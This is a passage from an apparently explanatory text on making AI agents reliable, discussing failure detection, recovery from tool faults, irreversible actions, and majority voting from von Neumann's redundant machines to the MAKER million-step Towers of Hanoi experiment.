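| Share of failures detected | Undetected failures per step | Chance of 100 steps without one |
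|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |

With 90% detection, the agent repeats fewer than one step in a hundred, so most of the overhead comes from checking. The ability to recover needn't reduce nominal value, because an agent whose actions always succeed never needs it.

Feedback can also correct systematic errors. If a car always pulls to the left, a driver who watches the road can steer slightly to the right. But a correction that is too strong causes new problems, as it did in Doyle's controllers.

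*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents recover from tool faults. Nine models attempted 400 tasks with simulated tools, such as finding a share price in euros. In each test, a tool returned either a visible error or a wrong result in the correct format. Some faults disappeared after one call. Others were permanent, so the agent had to find another route or, if there was none, stop. The table shows the average share of faults that the agents handled correctly when their instructions warned them that tools might fail.

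| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result | 28% | 18% |

Agents usually retry after an error message, but they seldom question a wrong result that looks normal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when there were no faults and 49% when there was a temporary visible error. Adding the warning to its instructions raised the 49% to 75.5%, which removed almost all of the loss. With temporary wrong results, the warning raised its success rate only from 6% to 28%.

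Among six open models from several developers, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 percentage points more success on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points more recovery from faults. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and newer models may do better.

Zhu and colleagues also found that agents recovered most often when the failed tool had a direct substitute, and less often when there was no alternative or when they had to find a new route through several tools. A designer could therefore improve recovery by adding direct substitutes for tools, without changing the agent.

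### When repair comes too late

Feedback can't help if the first error is irreversible, such as stepping off a cliff, even if the agent knows exactly what it did wrong. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of steps, 10% of those failures are irreversible, and it notices and repairs all the others. It has about a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without lasting damage, the same as an agent that can repair any failure it notices but misses 10% of them.

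Retrying can also cause irreversible harm. Of Zhu and colleagues' 270 tools, 123 perform actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or booking a flight. In their tests, a call that returns an error has not gone through, so retrying is safe. In real use, an action can go through despite an error message, so a retry can book the same flight twice or repeat a payment. Engineers can prevent this by giving each request a unique number, so that the service ignores duplicates. If neither the agent nor the service can undo an action, it needs a safeguard beforehand, such as human approval or a vote.

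### Voting on each step

Voting can catch a wrong decision before the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent makes the right choice at each step with probability 99%. It gets 100 steps right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now suppose it makes three independent tries at each step and follows the majority. The vote is wrong only if at least two tries are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to 97%, but the agent does three times as much computation. If the tries run at the same time, it needn't be much slower.

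This depends on the tries failing independently. Suppose half of each step's errors are shared, so that 0.5% of the time something in the input makes all three tries fail. The chance of success is then about 60%, roughly what an agent could achieve with a single try if it noticed and repaired half of its failures. Adding thousands of votes would raise this by less than one percentage point, because the shared errors alone limit it to 0.995^100, or 61%.

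The method is much older than language models. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that fail at random. In his simplest design, three copies of a machine send their outputs to another component, which returns the majority. This voting component can also fail. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the voting component fails with probability ε, the final output is wrong with probability

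ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If a machine repeats this at every stage, the error stays at about 1.03% when components fail 1% of the time, and at about 11% when they fail 8% of the time. If they fail one-sixth of the time or more, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss. The output can't be more reliable than the last component that handles it.

Each further stage also triples the number of components the design needs, so a calculation with 160 stages would need about 2 × 10^76. Von Neumann therefore proposed sending each signal along a large bundle of lines and restoring agreement among the lines after every operation. If components failed 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 lines in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. Adding 25% more lines would make the computer about 1,600 times as reliable.

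According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, von Neumann was unhappy with these results because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. Gács (1986) explains that such machines need so many parts because unreliable components lose stored information unless the machine keeps restoring it.

Voting takes far fewer resources for language-model agents, because an ordinary computer program counts the votes and almost never miscounts. But if a second language model judges which answer is best, its errors limit the result, as the voting component's errors do in von Neumann's design. Errors in carrying out the decision also limit the result. For example, a walking agent can still slip when three tries at the decision agree on where to put its foot.

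### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting with a system called MAKER, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. For each move, MAKER made separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move.

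MAKER collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the winner is correct with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The table shows the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Required lead, k | Each answer 99% accurate | Each answer 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
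| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | almost 100% |

The lead an answer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes and completed the puzzle without an error. Most moves needed three valid answers, so voting roughly tripled the cost of running the model.

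The main danger was that votes would repeat the same error. If the model gets a particular move right only 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing the correct move to 23%. MAKER therefore discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted and overlong answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

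Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 random moves twice and found none that failed both times. This makes widespread shared errors unlikely. But if one move in 10,000 always failed, a sample of that size would include no such moves about 37% of the time, and the full puzzle would contain about 100 of them. The successful full run is therefore better evidence against shared errors than the preliminary test, although it is only one run of an unusually regular task.

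Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle. They used the puzzle to test execution rather than planning, and the prompt already contained a correct strategy. Voting would have made the execution of a wrong strategy just as reliable.

Voting on small steps also makes an agent less flexible, because it requires a task that someone has already divided into steps and answers that a program can compare. If there are a thousand good ways to write a paragraph, two tries will almost never match. Larger steps don't help, because they give the tries more chances to differ. With 99% accuracy per step and the same lead, voting on blocks of 100 steps takes about 2.7 times as much computation as voting on single steps, and voting on blocks of 1,000 takes about 23,000 times as much. An agent that sees only one small step may also fail to notice that the plan no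 longer makes sense.

Letting the agents discuss their answers would allow more open-ended tasks, but it could also spread errors. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) points out that messages in such debates can be persuasive and confidently wrong. If one agent convinces the others of its mistake, their errors are no longer independent.

### Paying for computation instead of a detour

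The two paths beside the drop illustrate when such measures are worthwhile. Suppose the agent errs at 5% of steps, and the errors come from the program that chooses where to step rather than from its feet. Voting can then make the short path safer.

| Votes per step | Errors per step | Value of the short path | Decisions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −27.6 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.73% | −8.6 | 15 |
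| 5 | 0.12% | −5.6 | 25 |

The long path is worth −9 and takes 9 decisions. With three votes per step, the short path is better by about 0.4 points but takes 6 more decisions, so it is worth choosing only if the computation penalty per decision is less than about 0.07 points. With five votes, it is better by 3.4 points and takes 16 more decisions, so the penalty can be up to about 0.21 points per decision. If the penalty is small enough, the agent can take the short, nominally optimal path and make extra decisions instead of taking the long path.

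But if half of the errors are shared, the short path is worth at most about −16.9 no matter how many votes are taken, so the detour is still the better choice and the conflict remains. Voting also doesn't help if the agent chooses the right step but slips, and feedback can't undo a fall. The agent would need better boots to prevent slips or a railing to prevent falls. A robot that has to react within milliseconds may not have time for a vote or a check.

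Voting often requires far fewer extra decisions if the designer uses it only at the steps that need it. Suppose 5 of a task's 100 steps are irreversible, the agent chooses wrongly at 1% of steps, and it can notice and repair mistakes at the other 95. Taking three votes at each of those 5 steps requires 10 extra decisions, compared with 200 for the whole task. The chance of an irreversible mistake falls from 4.9% to 0.15% if the errors are independent, but only to about 2.5% if half of them are shared across votes. If an irreversible mistake would be very harmful, a policy that avoids those steps may still be the better choice.
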